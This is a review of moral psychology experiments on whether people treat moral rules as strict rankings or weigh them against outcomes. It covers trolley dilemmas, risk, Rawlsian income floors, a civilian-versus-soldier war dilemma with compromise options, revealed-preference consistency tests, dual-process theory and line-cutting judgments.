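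Killing one person to save 100 had the approval of 80 percent of readers, and killing 99 to save 100 had the approval of 27 percent, which implies that about half of people would accept the first but refuse the second. Someone who ranked either "never kill" or "fewest deaths" first would not give both answers. The estimate is rough, because each version had at most 30 readers and nobody answered more than one. The 20 percent who did not approve of killing one to save 100 include anyone who chose the midpoint of the scale, and with so few readers the true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 38 percent.

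In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) told participants that a virus would kill billions of people unless someone pushed the man. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) reports that 68 percent said the push would break a moral rule, but only 24 percent said it would be wrong, all things considered. So at least 44 percent thought the push broke a rule but was not wrong overall. Threshold deontologists judge catastrophes this way. A strict ranker could agree only by placing some other rule, such as preventing the end of humanity, above the rule against killing.

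Similar shares of people refused in the two studies, 20 percent when a hundred lives were at stake and 24 percent when billions were. If many people had thresholds between a hundred lives and billions, far fewer should have refused when billions were at stake. The comparison is loose because the studies used different stories and questions, but it suggests that a minority refuses however many lives are at stake. These people are the most likely to be strict rankers.

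Smaller increases in the number of people at risk have smaller effects. Bartels gave 71 students 14 dilemmas, with either six or 20 people at risk. On a scale from 0 (refuse) to 1 (sacrifice one person), the average answer was 0.45 for six people and 0.54 for 20, and it was higher for 20 in 12 of the 14 dilemmas. In the footbridge case it rose from 0.10 to 0.27, still far below the 0.73 for the switch case with only six people at risk. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* also reports more willingness to sacrifice one person for 15 than for five in both the switch and footbridge cases.

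Bartels also tested a version that kept the six people but added a vivid description of the harm. In one dilemma, someone in a group hiding from soldiers has to smother a crying baby to keep it quiet, and the added sentences described the baby struggling to breathe. Such descriptions lowered the average answer from 0.45 to 0.37, about as large a change as 14 additional lives produced. A threshold that depends only on the number of lives cannot explain this, and neither can a strict ranking, because the description doesn't change the numbers or which rules the act breaks.

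The students had also rated their agreement with absolute rules, such as never harming another person. Those who agreed more were less willing to sacrifice anyone, with a correlation of −0.32 across all the dilemmas. The correlation was weakest, at −0.19, and no longer reliable when 20 people were at risk, the largest number in the dilemmas.

People may also set the rule aside with little effort when the numbers are large. According to the dual-process theory of moral judgment, people reject killing quickly and intuitively, and accept it only after slower reasoning. In *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) put participants under mental load or time pressure and found that accepting a killing can become effortless when one death saves, say, 500 people. Ryazanov and colleagues object that in some of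 these scenarios everyone would die if nobody acted, including the person to be killed. Bartels's crying baby is such a case, because the soldiers would kill the baby along with everyone else. People who accept killing someone who would die anyway might still refuse to kill someone who would otherwise survive.

### Ratios and personal thresholds

A threshold could depend on the ratio of lives saved to lives taken or on the difference between them. Harry's plan received an average rating of −2.23 when it meant killing 99 people to save 100, and 0.11 when it meant killing one to save two. The difference is one life in both cases, so the ratio seems to matter even when the difference stays the same.

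Ryazanov and colleagues then kept the ratio at two and raised the difference. Forty-nine percent of participants approved of killing one person to save two, 48 percent approved of killing ten to save 20, and 59 percent approved of killing 100 to save 200, which is no reliable change. They repeated the test with a more detailed story, in which a missile is about to hit a house full of people and a man can destroy the missile with a rocket whose explosion will kill people in a field below. Approval was 80, 80 and 77 percent.

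Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the higher approval to the concrete details. But the stories also differ morally, because Harry's plan requires the bystander's death, while the deaths in the field are a side effect of stopping the missile. Nelkin and colleagues think people are right to judge by the ratio, since trading 100 lives for 200 seems equivalent to trading one life for two a hundred times.

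All these figures compare groups, so they don't show any individual's threshold. Wolff, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues (2019), in *Interindividual neural differences in moral decision-making are mediated by alpha power*, measured individual thresholds before recording participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). Participants read a dilemma that resembled the footbridge case but gave no exact numbers. They then saw pictures of 12 stick figures, with those who would die on the left and those who would be saved on the right, and had two seconds to answer whether the trade was acceptable. Each of the 11 divisions, from one killed and 11 saved to 11 killed and one saved, appeared ten times. The researchers used the answers to estimate the point at which each person switched from yes to no.

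The thresholds of the 34 people in the analysis ranged from 1:11 to 5:7. The largest group would kill five to save seven, and the rest were spread roughly evenly over the four stricter thresholds. This is good evidence that people differ in how many lives must be saved before they accept killing. The study can't show how many people refuse at every ratio, because everyone in the EEG session had accepted killing one to save 11. The numbers killed and saved always totaled 12, so the ratio and the difference between them rose together, and the thresholds could depend on either.

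Participants took longer to answer near their own threshold (902 milliseconds on average) than far from it (763 milliseconds). People who weigh lives should slow down when the two sides are nearly balanced, while people who check only whether someone gets killed should be equally quick at every ratio. But the pictures near most people's thresholds were also closer to an even split, which made them harder to read at a glance and could account for some of the delay. The task may also have encouraged weighing because only the numbers changed from one picture to the next. Bartels and Medin's series of rising numbers seemed to have the same effect.

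### Strict priority and small risks

Someone who ranks moral rules strictly and first compares options by their chance of causing a death would hardly ever reach the lower rules, because two options almost never carry exactly the same risk. They could not drive to a concert if staying at home were even slightly less likely to kill someone.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described a problem for absolute moral rules in 2006. In their example, a skier is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The skier may be innocent, or may be a would-be murderer, whom it is permissible to shoot. If the rule against killing the innocent forbids the shot whenever there is any chance of innocence, it rules out nearly every attempt to defend others by force. If the rule allows the shot when that chance is below a cut-off,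 and there is a second skier on another slope, each shot may be permissible alone even though firing both raises the chance of killing at least one innocent person above the cut-off.

Huemer's example of two acts that each carry a 4 percent risk extends the problem to strict priorities of every kind. In *Moral priorities under risk*, Chad Lee-Stronach replies that such critics have overlooked tools in decision theory. If he is right, someone who ranks moral priorities strictly can be reasonable about risk. That would not show whether ordinary people treat risk as strict rankers do, with or without a cut-off.

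Some people say they tolerate no risk to others, however small, and the questionnaire Bartels used includes a statement of this view. Few people judge cases that way. In another version of Harry's story, the plan saved two people and had a 2 percent chance of killing one bystander. In that version, 81 percent of participants approved, compared with 48 percent when the bystander was certain to die.

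Two kinds of people could produce this change. Strict rankers with a cut-off of, say, 5 percent would ignore the smaller risk. People who weigh expected deaths would also approve, because a 2 percent chance of one death counts as 0.02 deaths, and saving two lives at that price is a bargain. Ryazanov and colleagues therefore define an expected ratio:

expected ratio = (people saved × chance of saving them) / (people killed × chance of killing them)

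For Harry's risky plan it is (2 × 1)/(1 × 0.02) = 100, the same as for killing one person to save 100. If people follow the expected ratio, changing the risk of harm should make no difference as long as the number of possible victims changes to compensate. If they use a cut-off, approval should fall sharply once the risk passes it. Two experiments with the missile story, each with more than 600 participants, produced these approval rates:

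| Expected ratio | 1% chance of killing many, certain rescue | Certain killing, certain rescue | Certain killing, to remove a 1% threat to many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 78% | 64% and 72% | 27% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% and 87% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 86% and 93% | 44% |

The middle column has two figures because both experiments included those cases. In the top row, the rocket had a 1 percent chance of killing 400 people to save five, was certain to kill four to save five, or was certain to kill four to stop a missile that had a 1 percent chance of killing 500.

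In the experiment that varied the risk of harm, average approval was 83 percent when the risk was 1 percent and 77 percent when the deaths were certain, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most participants treated a small risk to many people much like certain death for a few, so they apparently neither refused every risk nor ignored small ones.

Participants were much less tolerant of uncertainty about the benefit. Most would kill four people to save five for certain, but only 27 percent would kill four to remove a 1 percent threat to 500, even though the expected number of lives saved is the same. Ryazanov and colleagues compare this with people's preference for a sure gain of money over a gamble. So participants were not simply maximizing the expected number of lives saved. They were not ranking "never kill" first either, since anyone who did would have refused in all three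 columns.

An earlier set of experiments complicates this. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, asked whether Harry should save two people by adding 25 percentage points to the risk that four bystanders would die. The expected cost is always one life, but the starting risk differed between versions:

| Change in the bystanders' risk of death | Average rating (−5 to 5) |
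|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | 1.55 |
| 25% to 50% | 1.19 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.89 |
| 75% to 100% | −0.55 |

Someone who tolerates no added risk should reject all four plans, and someone who thinks it especially wrong to endanger people who were safe should object most to the first plan, but that was the most popular one. The sharp drop in the last row looks more like a cut-off just short of certainty, as if some participants would impose a risk but not make anyone's death certain. In the missile story, certain deaths were about as acceptable as small risks, possibly because the smaller risks threatened more people, whereas the number of bystanders here was always four. The pattern here became stronger when participants compared the plans side by side, so it probably wasn't a mistake.

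In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo described a ship's captain who can rescue 45 of 50 stranded people for certain, or try a rescue with a 90 percent chance of saving all 50 and a 10 percent chance of saving none. Anyone who gives strict priority to avoiding any chance of the worst outcome, here losing all 50, must choose the certain rescue. Yet the least common answer was that the captain had to choose it. More participants said the captain had to gamble, and more said either choice was allowed. Yeo found the same order in a case about dispersing toxic gas. About half of the 400 participants failed an attention check, which left 201 usable answers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

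### Whether participants believe the stated outcomes

All these studies depend on participants accepting what the story tells them, and often they don't. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies, with 968 participants, in which people replaced the stated outcomes with their own estimates of what would happen, even when the story explicitly said that an action would have a particular result. Those estimates influenced their moral judgments. Someone who refuses to push the man may simply doubt that his body would stop a trolley.

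Shou and colleagues measured these doubts across 18 dilemmas. On average, participants gave the five workers an 84 percent chance of surviving if someone threw the switch, but only 69 percent if someone pushed the man. Across all the dilemmas, they treated the rescue as certain only 14 percent of the time, although they had read that it "will" succeed. They chose to kill more often when they thought the rescue was more likely to succeed.

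People might have adjusted these estimates afterwards to justify their choices. Shou and colleagues tested this by repeating four dilemmas with an attractive third option, such as shutting off the ventilation to stop toxic fumes from reaching anyone. Participants who preferred that option did not have to justify killing or refusing to kill, yet their estimates were about the same as before. The doubts therefore seem to reflect what people actually believed would happen.

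In a second experiment, with 272 participants, Shou and colleagues replaced "will" with "100%" in half of the questionnaires. Approval of the push rose from 36 to 43 percent, and approval of the switch from 78 to 82 percent. Doubt therefore explains some refusals. But the gap between the two cases shrank only from 43 points to 39, so either most of the gap has another cause or people still doubt outcomes that are stated as certain.

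These doubts probably make strict rankers look more common than they are. Some of the people who refused to kill one to save 100, or to push a man to save billions, may have thought the plan would fail. The 20 to 25 percent who refused would then include people who doubted the plan as well as people with an absolute rule.

Doubts about the outcome explain much less of the effect of numbers. Someone who thinks a rescue has a 70 percent chance of success would expect to save 70 people on average when 100 are in danger, and 1.4 when two are. A strict ranker would refuse to kill in either case. The effect is also not explained by participants expecting the victim to survive. On average, they put the man's chance of dying at 86 percent if someone pushed him, and a ban on killing that permits so high a risk is hardly strict.

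### An income floor instead of strict priority

Research on economic justice can test strict priority in cases that do not involve killing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that inequalities are unjust unless they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Under this principle, no gain for everyone else, however large, can make up for a loss to that group. Rawls thought people would choose this principle if they had to agree on rules for society without knowing their own place in it.

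Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested that prediction from the 1980s on, with several colleagues. Groups of five students discussed four principles and tried to agree on one:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible, as Rawls proposed.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible while letting nobody fall below a floor.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest.

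About four in five groups chose to maximize average income with a floor on the lowest income, and hardly any chose Rawls's principle. The experimenters then randomly assigned each student to an income class and paid them according to the chosen principle.

Suppose the lowest income is $15,000 in one society and $14,000 in another, while the average is $30,000 in the first and $40,000 in the second. Rawls's principle selects the first society. A group with a floor of $12,000 selects the second, because both societies meet the floor and the second has the higher average. The group accepts a $1,000 loss for the poorest in return for a large gain to others, a trade that strict priority for the worst off forbids.

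The floor principle is still partly lexicographic because it applies a yes-or-no rule first (nobody below the floor) and considers average income only among societies that meet it. The group makes its trade-off earlier, when it decides how high to set the floor and therefore how much average income to give up. The students also knew they might end up poor themselves, so caution about their own pay may have influenced them as much as their sense of justice. Their priority for the poor ends once the poor have enough, whereas in threshold deontology a rule loses its priority when the consequences of keeping it become too bad.

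### How well threshold deontology fits

Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that people's judgments are consistent with threshold deontology, but not with an absolute ban on killing or a pure concern for outcomes. This seems right for most participants. Threshold deontology accounts for the many people who would refuse to kill 99 to save 100 but agree to kill one to save 100, and for those who said that pushing the man to save billions would break a rule without being wrong. However, the theory fits partly because it is flexible. Each person can have a different threshold, and the same person may need a high threshold for the footbridge and a low one for the switch. Even with this flexibility, the theory doesn't explain the effect of vivid descriptions.

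A rule with a threshold is also hard to distinguish from ordinary weighing. Suppose a person gives each death they cause a weight of w and each death they fail to prevent a weight of 1. Killing K people to save S others is then worth it if S > wK, or S/K > w. A threshold on the ratio of lives saved to lives taken is therefore an exchange rate. The person in the table who kills only to save more than 20 times as many has w = 20, and an absolute ban is the limit as w grows without bound. A threshold on the difference, S − K, is also a form of weighing, with a single fixed penalty for breaking the rule.

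The extra weight must apply to killings the person commits, not to killings in general. Nelkin and colleagues consider a theory on which a killing is a worse outcome than a natural death, whoever commits it. In Harry's story, terrorists will kill the people he fails to save. On that theory, one killing is always better than two, so killing one person to save two should be as clearly right as killing one to save 100, but participants judged the two cases very differently. This agrees with Baron and Spranca's view that people with protected values care especially about their own part in a harm.

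Philosophers who accept a threshold usually think of it less as weighing than as an exception for catastrophes. Charles Fried wrote in 1978 that a catastrophe is a special situation in which the usual categories of right and wrong no longer apply, and that such exceptions do not make right and wrong a matter of degree. If ordinary people thought this way, their thresholds should cluster at the scale of disasters. But nearly half of Harry's judges would kill one person to save two, and everyone in Wolff and colleagues' analysis had a threshold of 11 or fewer lives saved for each life taken. These people are better described as giving moderately large weight to not killing anyone themselves than as following a rule that gives way only in catastrophes.

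Thresholds and weights would still differ psychologically. If a rule binds absolutely up to a threshold, a person's confidence in refusing should stay the same as the number of lives rises, then reverse abruptly. If the person weighs the rule against the lives, confidence should weaken steadily before it reverses. Ryazanov and colleagues found that average confidence changed with the ratio, but each participant judged only one case. Sudden reversals at different points in different people would produce much the same averages as gradual change in everyone.

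## Dilemmas that allow a compromise

Trolley problems offer only two answers, so a person who would prefer something in between has to choose an extreme. This hides a difference between ranking values and weighing them. A strict ranker has no reason to give up any of the higher-ranked value, but someone who weighs two values may want to partly satisfy both. Psychologists call an answer that does this a compromise judgment.

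In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues give the example of a forager who has a sick brother to feed and a neighbor who shares too few of her fish. The forager might feel it is right to steal three of her ten fish, which helps the brother without harming the neighbor too badly. Guzmán and colleagues then wrote a wartime dilemma that also allows compromises and gave it to 1,745 people.

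### The war dilemma

Countries A and B have been at war for years, and A is now certain to win. A can fight B's army with conventional weapons, which will kill soldiers from both sides in equal numbers. It can also bomb B's cities, which will kill civilians but make B surrender sooner, or do some of each. Participants, who were to imagine that they belonged to neither country, chose the outcome that felt morally right. In one scenario they had five options:

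| Civilians killed (millions) | Soldiers killed (millions) | Total deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

Researchers usually call the first option deontological, because it spares every bystander, and the last utilitarian, because the fewest people die. The three options in between are compromises.

Each participant answered 21 such scenarios. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian killed saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so killing as many civilians as the scenario allowed always led to the fewest deaths. Six scenarios had only the two extreme options, as in a trolley problem. The other 15 had at least one compromise.

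Participants answered the same 21 scenarios twice, with one fact changed between the two versions. Everyone saw the basic version, either first or second, in which B's civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers on both sides were draftees. In the other version, 845 people read that the civilians had supported the war, and 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered.

Overall, 71 percent of participants chose a compromise at least once. The shares in each version were:

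| Version | Compromised at least once | Switched between extremes | Always chose fewest deaths | Never bombed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 57% | 5% | 29% | 9% |
| Neither group was willing | 64% | 6% | 17% | 14% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 47% | 8% | 10% | 36% |

Careless clicking cannot explain most of these compromises. In each version, 85 percent of the people who compromised did so at least three times, and on average they chose a compromise in about nine of the 15 scenarios that offered one.

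### Working out the exchange rate

The average participant saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. (The same happened in the six scenarios without a compromise, in line with the effect of ratios in trolley problems.) Guzmán and colleagues summarized the average answers with a "rightness function", which gives each outcome a score for how right it feels. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, the score is

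v(c, s) = α^k × c^(1−k) + (1 − α)^k × s^(1−k), where k = 1/σ

Here α is the weight on civilians, from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that both groups count equally. The other number, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which sets how strongly choices respond when a civilian death saves more or fewer soldiers. In the basic version, the best fit was α = 0.61 and σ = 1.99. Rounding σ to 2 turns the powers into square roots:

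v(c, s) = √(0.61c) + √(0.39s)

A square root rises quickly at first and then more slowly, so the first million people saved in a group add more to the score than the second million, which is why compromises score well. In the scenario with five options, killing no civilians scores 1.56 and killing all 4 million scores 1.53. Killing 1, 2 or 3 million scores 1.98, 2.19 and 2.03 respectively. The highest-scoring option is to kill 2 million civilians, which saves 3 million of the 6 million soldiers.

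If participants could choose any split, and each civilian death saved r soldiers, the highest score would come from saving this share of the soldiers:

share saved = 0.39r / (0.61 + 0.39r)

With r = 2, for example, the share is 0.78/1.39, or 56 percent. The table shows the shares calculated from each version's fitted weights at three rates, beside the shares that a strict ranking would produce.

| | 1.5 soldiers saved per civilian | 2 per civilian | 3.5 per civilian |
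|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted average, neither group willing | 49% | 56% | 69% |
| Fitted average, civilians supported the war | 61% | 67% | 78% |
| Fitted average, soldiers volunteered | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Strict ranking, sparing civilians first | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strict ranking, fewest deaths first | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who puts civilians first would never get as far as considering the soldiers, because no two options kill the same number of civilians.

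The fitted function implies a varying exchange rate between civilians and soldiers. When equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive, one more civilian is worth about 1.25 soldiers in the basic version. The figure rises to about 2.1 if the soldiers volunteered and falls to just under 1 if the civilians supported the war. Each additional civilian is worth more when fewer civilians survive.

A group's average can look like the result of weighing even when no one in the group weighs anything. If half the participants had put civilians first and half had put minimizing deaths first, they would have saved 50 percent of the soldiers on average. But no individual would have compromised, and the average would have stayed at 50 percent at every rate.

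Changing who was willing to take part also led 78 percent of participants to answer their two versions differently, usually in the direction one would expect if people who chose the war should bear more of its losses. 69 percent of participants never sacrificed more members of a group when it was unwilling than when it was willing. Fewer than 1 percent of simulated participants showed this pattern when each of their answers was drawn at random from the real answers to that scenario.

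### How many participants could be strict rankers

Only 367 people, or 21 percent, chose the same extreme in every scenario of both versions, so at most that many could have applied one fixed, strict ranking to civilians and soldiers throughout. Many of them may have been weighing lives against each other instead of ranking them. A person who counts every life equally has an exchange rate of one to one and will always choose the fewest deaths. A person who thinks a civilian is worth ten soldiers would never bomb in this experiment, because each civilian death saved at most seven soldiers.

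The limit of 367 is approximate because it assumes that nobody clicked the wrong option. About a tenth of participants compromised only once or twice in the basic version, and a few of them may have been strict rankers who did so by mistake. The limit also leaves out anyone whose top rule involves consent. Someone whose first priority is protecting people who did not choose the war might spare every civilian when the soldiers are volunteers, but choose the fewest deaths when neither group is willing. In the basic version alone, 31 percent of participants stuck to one extreme, which gives a more generous limit.

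Some features of the experiment may have made strict ranking look rarer than it is. Participants saw a long series of menus on which only the numbers changed, and Bartels and Medin's work on protected values suggests that such a series makes people think some trade-off is normal. Participants were also judging what a country should do, while protected values seem to concern mainly a person's own acts. The rule "never kill" could not guide participants, because country A kills enemy soldiers if it does not bomb, so the dilemma tests a narrower rule against killing civilians.

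Even so, only 14 percent of participants never bombed in the basic version, compared with roughly 20 to 25 percent who still refuse to kill in forced choices when the numbers are largest. The stories differ too much for a precise comparison, but some people who refuse in a forced choice may be willing to accept a compromise.

### Consistent compromises

People might also compromise because they cannot decide. Someone torn between two absolute rules could pick a middle option at random and pick a different one the next time. Guzmán and colleagues checked for this with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which economists use to test whether a person's choices are consistent with one another.

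Choosing an option reveals that a person finds it at least as right as everything else on the menu. GARP also assumes that saving more people in one group is better if the other group does no worse. A person violates GARP when these comparisons run in a circle. In Guzmán and colleagues' own example, someone makes three choices, shown here as (civilians spared, soldiers saved) in millions:

| Options | Choice |
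|---|---|
| (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (2, 2) |
| (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |
| (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 5), (0, 7) | (0, 7) |

The first choice implies that (2, 2) is at least as right as (1, 4), which is clearly better than (1, 3). The second implies that (1, 3) is at least as right as (0, 7). The third implies that (0, 7) is at least as right as (2, 3), which is clearly better than (2, 2). Together, the three choices imply that (2, 2) is better than itself. This circle of five outcomes counts as 15 violations, one for each pair of outcomes and one for each outcome compared with itself. Over all 21 scenarios, a person could make up to 152 violations.

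Real participants made a median of zero violations. Simulated participants who answered at random made a median of 61, and those who copied the average response to each scenario, but drew each answer independently, made 45 in the basic version. Depending on the version, 71 to 78 percent of real participants made no violations, as did 58 to 64 percent of those who compromised. About nine in ten compromisers made seven or fewer. By comparison, when Guzmán and colleagues took perfectly consistent sets of answers from the basic version and changed one answer at random, only 39 percent remained free of violations.

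A strict ranker would also pass the test, so these results are not evidence against strict ranking. A person who always spares as many civilians as possible, and considers soldiers only to break ties, never contradicts an earlier choice. Guzmán and colleagues describe this rule as a lexicographic preference. The evidence against ranking is that people compromised and that their answers changed with the number of soldiers each civilian death would save. The GARP results also show that most of the compromises were not random.

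Passing the test also does not prove that a person weighed anything. Guzmán and colleagues write that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP, but "always sacrifice half of each group" would satisfy it if every split were available. That rule picks the same outcome as maximizing c × s, the number of civilians spared times the number of soldiers saved. But it cannot explain the average answers, because someone following it would save half the soldiers at every rate.

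The same rule also weakens their conclusion that the judgments must have come from intuition. They argue that nobody could stay consistent by conscious reasoning, because that would require keeping track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. But a person who consciously decided to split the losses in half would not need to remember any earlier answers. The experiment is good evidence that people make moral trade-offs, but weaker evidence that they do so unconsciously.

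### Greene's non-negotiable demands

Guzmán and colleagues designed the dilemma to challenge the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which the psychologist Joshua Greene developed with several colleagues. In this theory, an emotional reaction to the harmful act makes people refuse to push the man off the footbridge, while reasoning about harms and benefits makes them willing to push. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of the theory, calls it perhaps the most influential theory from research on sacrificial dilemmas.

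Some of the evidence for two separate processes comes from patients with brain damage. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have weaker emotional responses, were much more willing than others to sacrifice one person for several. Cornelia McCormick and colleagues found that people with damage to the hippocampus were less willing than others to do so. Greene originally thought that the emotional response was also the faster one, but has since accepted that the evidence on speed does not support this.

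In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene distinguished two kinds of emotion. "Currency" emotions give a consideration weight that others can exceed. "Alarm" emotions act as commands, such as a command not to harm an innocent person. Cushman and Greene (2012), in *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure*, used this idea to explain why some dilemmas seem impossible to resolve. They proposed that the mind treats the conflicting responses "as absolute demands, rather than fungible preferences", so it cannot settle the conflict by weighing one against the other. They called the proposal speculative and said it should be tested.

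A command that nothing can outweigh resembles the top rule in a strict ranking. Unlike a strict ranking, the theory allows reasoning to override the command sometimes, so the same person may refuse to kill in one case and agree to in another. But if the command and the demand from reasoning are both absolute, people should always choose one extreme or the other and never find a compromise right.

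Guzmán and colleagues chose the bombing of civilians because it ought to set off such an alarm if anything does. The harm is avoidable and is a means to an end, not a side effect. The bombing of cities in the Second World War caused so much outrage that international law now forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. They concluded that the frequent compromises rule out the idea of non-negotiable demands.

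In the letter *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny...* (2023), Greene objected that dual-process theory leaves room for compromises. He pointed to earlier work with Amitai Shenhav, which proposed that the brain integrates emotional responses with assessments of the consequences. On this view, two processes can produce conflicting responses, which a further step can combine.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the letter had missed their main point, that the compromises were consistent with one another. They argued that Greene and Shenhav had only studied how acceptable people found extreme options, and that their model was too vague to predict how many civilians a person would sacrifice. The model also had no mechanism for finding the best available option, which Cosmides and colleagues think such consistency requires.

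Greene seems right that the theory as a whole can survive. Two processes could supply the considerations people then weigh, and the evidence from brain damage does not depend on either process being absolute. But defending the theory this way means giving up the part that resembles strict ranking. If the brain integrates an aversion to killing with the number of lives saved, enough lives can outweigh the aversion. The two sides still disagree about how people combine moral considerations, but neither side's model now requires the rule against harm to be absolute.

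### A version with military cadets

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American military cadets a simpler version of the dilemma, with one scenario and a choice between the two extremes and three compromises. The cadets had spent three months working with an advisor on simulated missions, and 41 of them had a humanoid robot as their advisor. Before getting any advice on the dilemma, 61 percent chose a compromise, and the rest were about evenly split between the extremes.

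Tossell and colleagues say that this replicates the earlier result, but the two figures measure different things. The 64 percent in Guzmán and colleagues' basic version is the share of participants who compromised at least once. Participants chose a compromise only about 37 percent of the time when one was available, so the cadets were considerably more inclined to compromise on a given question. Tossell and colleagues used a single scenario, so they could not test whether the cadets' answers were consistent or would change with the number of soldiers saved.

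The advisor then recommended minimizing total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. When the advisor next recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of them returned to their original answer. Human and robot advisors had about the same influence. The advice contained no new facts about the war, so someone with a settled ranking or settled weights should have ignored it. Some cadets may simply have been deferring to a teammate.

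## Whether the order of rules stays fixed across situations

The cadets' changes of mind raise the question of whether people rank moral rules the same way from one case to the next. Psychologists have tested this with everyday rules that people sometimes think are fine to break, and with sacrificial dilemmas presented in more than one way.

### When people allow cutting in line

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied when people think someone may ignore the rule that a line serves people in the order they arrive. They analyzed answers from 301 people, each of whom read about a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. The study used 25 scenarios. At the deli, for example, one customer has dropped a soup spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one just wants a sandwich. Participants said whether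 each person could go ahead without waiting. They also rated how much better or worse off this would leave the person cutting in and the others in line, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

At the deli, participants approved most often of the diabetic cutting in line and least often of the person who wanted a sandwich, with the other customers spread out in between. The rating most closely related to permission was the one about everyone cutting in, a kind of thinking Awad and colleagues call universalization. Participants were also less likely to permit cutting when they thought it would hurt the others in line, but their ratings of the benefit to the person cutting made no reliable difference. Yet they approved of the diabetic much more often than the sandwich buyer, which suggests that need affected their answers in a way the benefit rating did not capture.

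Participants also judged cutting at the airport differently from cutting at the deli or the bathroom. But the reasons for cutting differed between the three places, so the place itself may not explain the difference in judgments. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes more line-cutting scenarios, with 403 participants and a classroom as a fourth location. Those scenarios varied how long the cutter would delay the line, how badly off the cutter would be without cutting, and whether cutting defeated the purpose of the line.

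Awad and colleagues modeled the judgments by extending a conditional preference network, or CP-net. A CP-net stores preferences that hold only under stated conditions, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. The extended version has three layers. The first records the scenario, including the place and the reason for cutting in line. The second contains evaluations that can depend on the scenario, such as the harm to the last person in line. The third is the verdict, which can depend on both of the other layers. A direct link from the place to the verdict represents a quick judgment by rule, while a path through the evaluations represents slower reasoning. In the journal version, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) found that this model predicted participants' answers better than standard machine-learning methods.

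The model has no single order of rules for all situations, so it doesn't predict that the order stays fixed. But its success doesn't rule out a ranking with conditions. Someone who ranks medical emergencies above waiting in turn, and waiting in turn above convenience, would let the diabetic skip the line and make the sandwich buyer wait.

### Wording and purpose

Before people can apply a ranking of rules, they have to decide whether an act breaks a rule. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller disagreed about how people decide this, using the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. Hart thought the wording settled clear cases, such as an ordinary car. Fuller thought people always have to consider the rule's purpose, and asked whether the rule would keep out a working military truck that local people wanted to display as a memorial.

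In one experiment, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant that banned dogs after one had annoyed its customers. Of those who judged a customer with a misbehaved dog, 97 percent said the customer broke the rule, compared with 48 percent for a guide dog and 7 percent for a goldfish. The answers depended on both the rule's wording (whether the animal was a dog) and its purpose (whether the animal bothered anyone). On seven-point scales, each extra point for being a dog raised the odds of a "yes" by 57 percent, and each extra point for bothering customers raised them by 30 percent. Further experiments, which varied wording and purpose separately across a wider set of rules, also found that wording had the larger effect.

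If people ranked wording strictly above purpose, nearly all would have said that the guide dog broke the rule. Some may have applied an exception they already knew, since many countries require restaurants to admit guide dogs. But if a rule's purpose helps determine what counts as breaking it, people can keep a strict ranking in name while weighing competing concerns when they decide whether a rule was broken. Someone who claims never to lie but doesn't count compliments on a bad haircut as lies has traded off honesty against kindness without admitting it. When participants in the further experiments judged spontaneously, they were also more likely to see a violation if they thought the person deserved blame. This effect disappeared under conditions that encouraged analysis.

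### Duties that can each be overridden

Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell think people have no fixed order of duties. In their theory, called deontological coherence, people recognize many rights and duties, and any of them can give way to another. *Moral judgment as reasoning by constraint satisfaction* (Holyoak and Powell, 2019) describes judgment as a process in which emotions, beliefs, values and moral principles influence one another, partly outside awareness, until they fit together.

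Suppose someone on the way to meet a friend passes an injured stranger. The duty to keep a promise favors walking on, and the duty to help favors stopping. The belief that the friend will understand weakens the case for walking on, and sympathy for the stranger strengthens the case for stopping. As the person leans toward stopping, the promise starts to seem less important. In a strict ranking, only the rules influence the verdict, but in a coherence model the verdict can also change how much a rule seems to matter.

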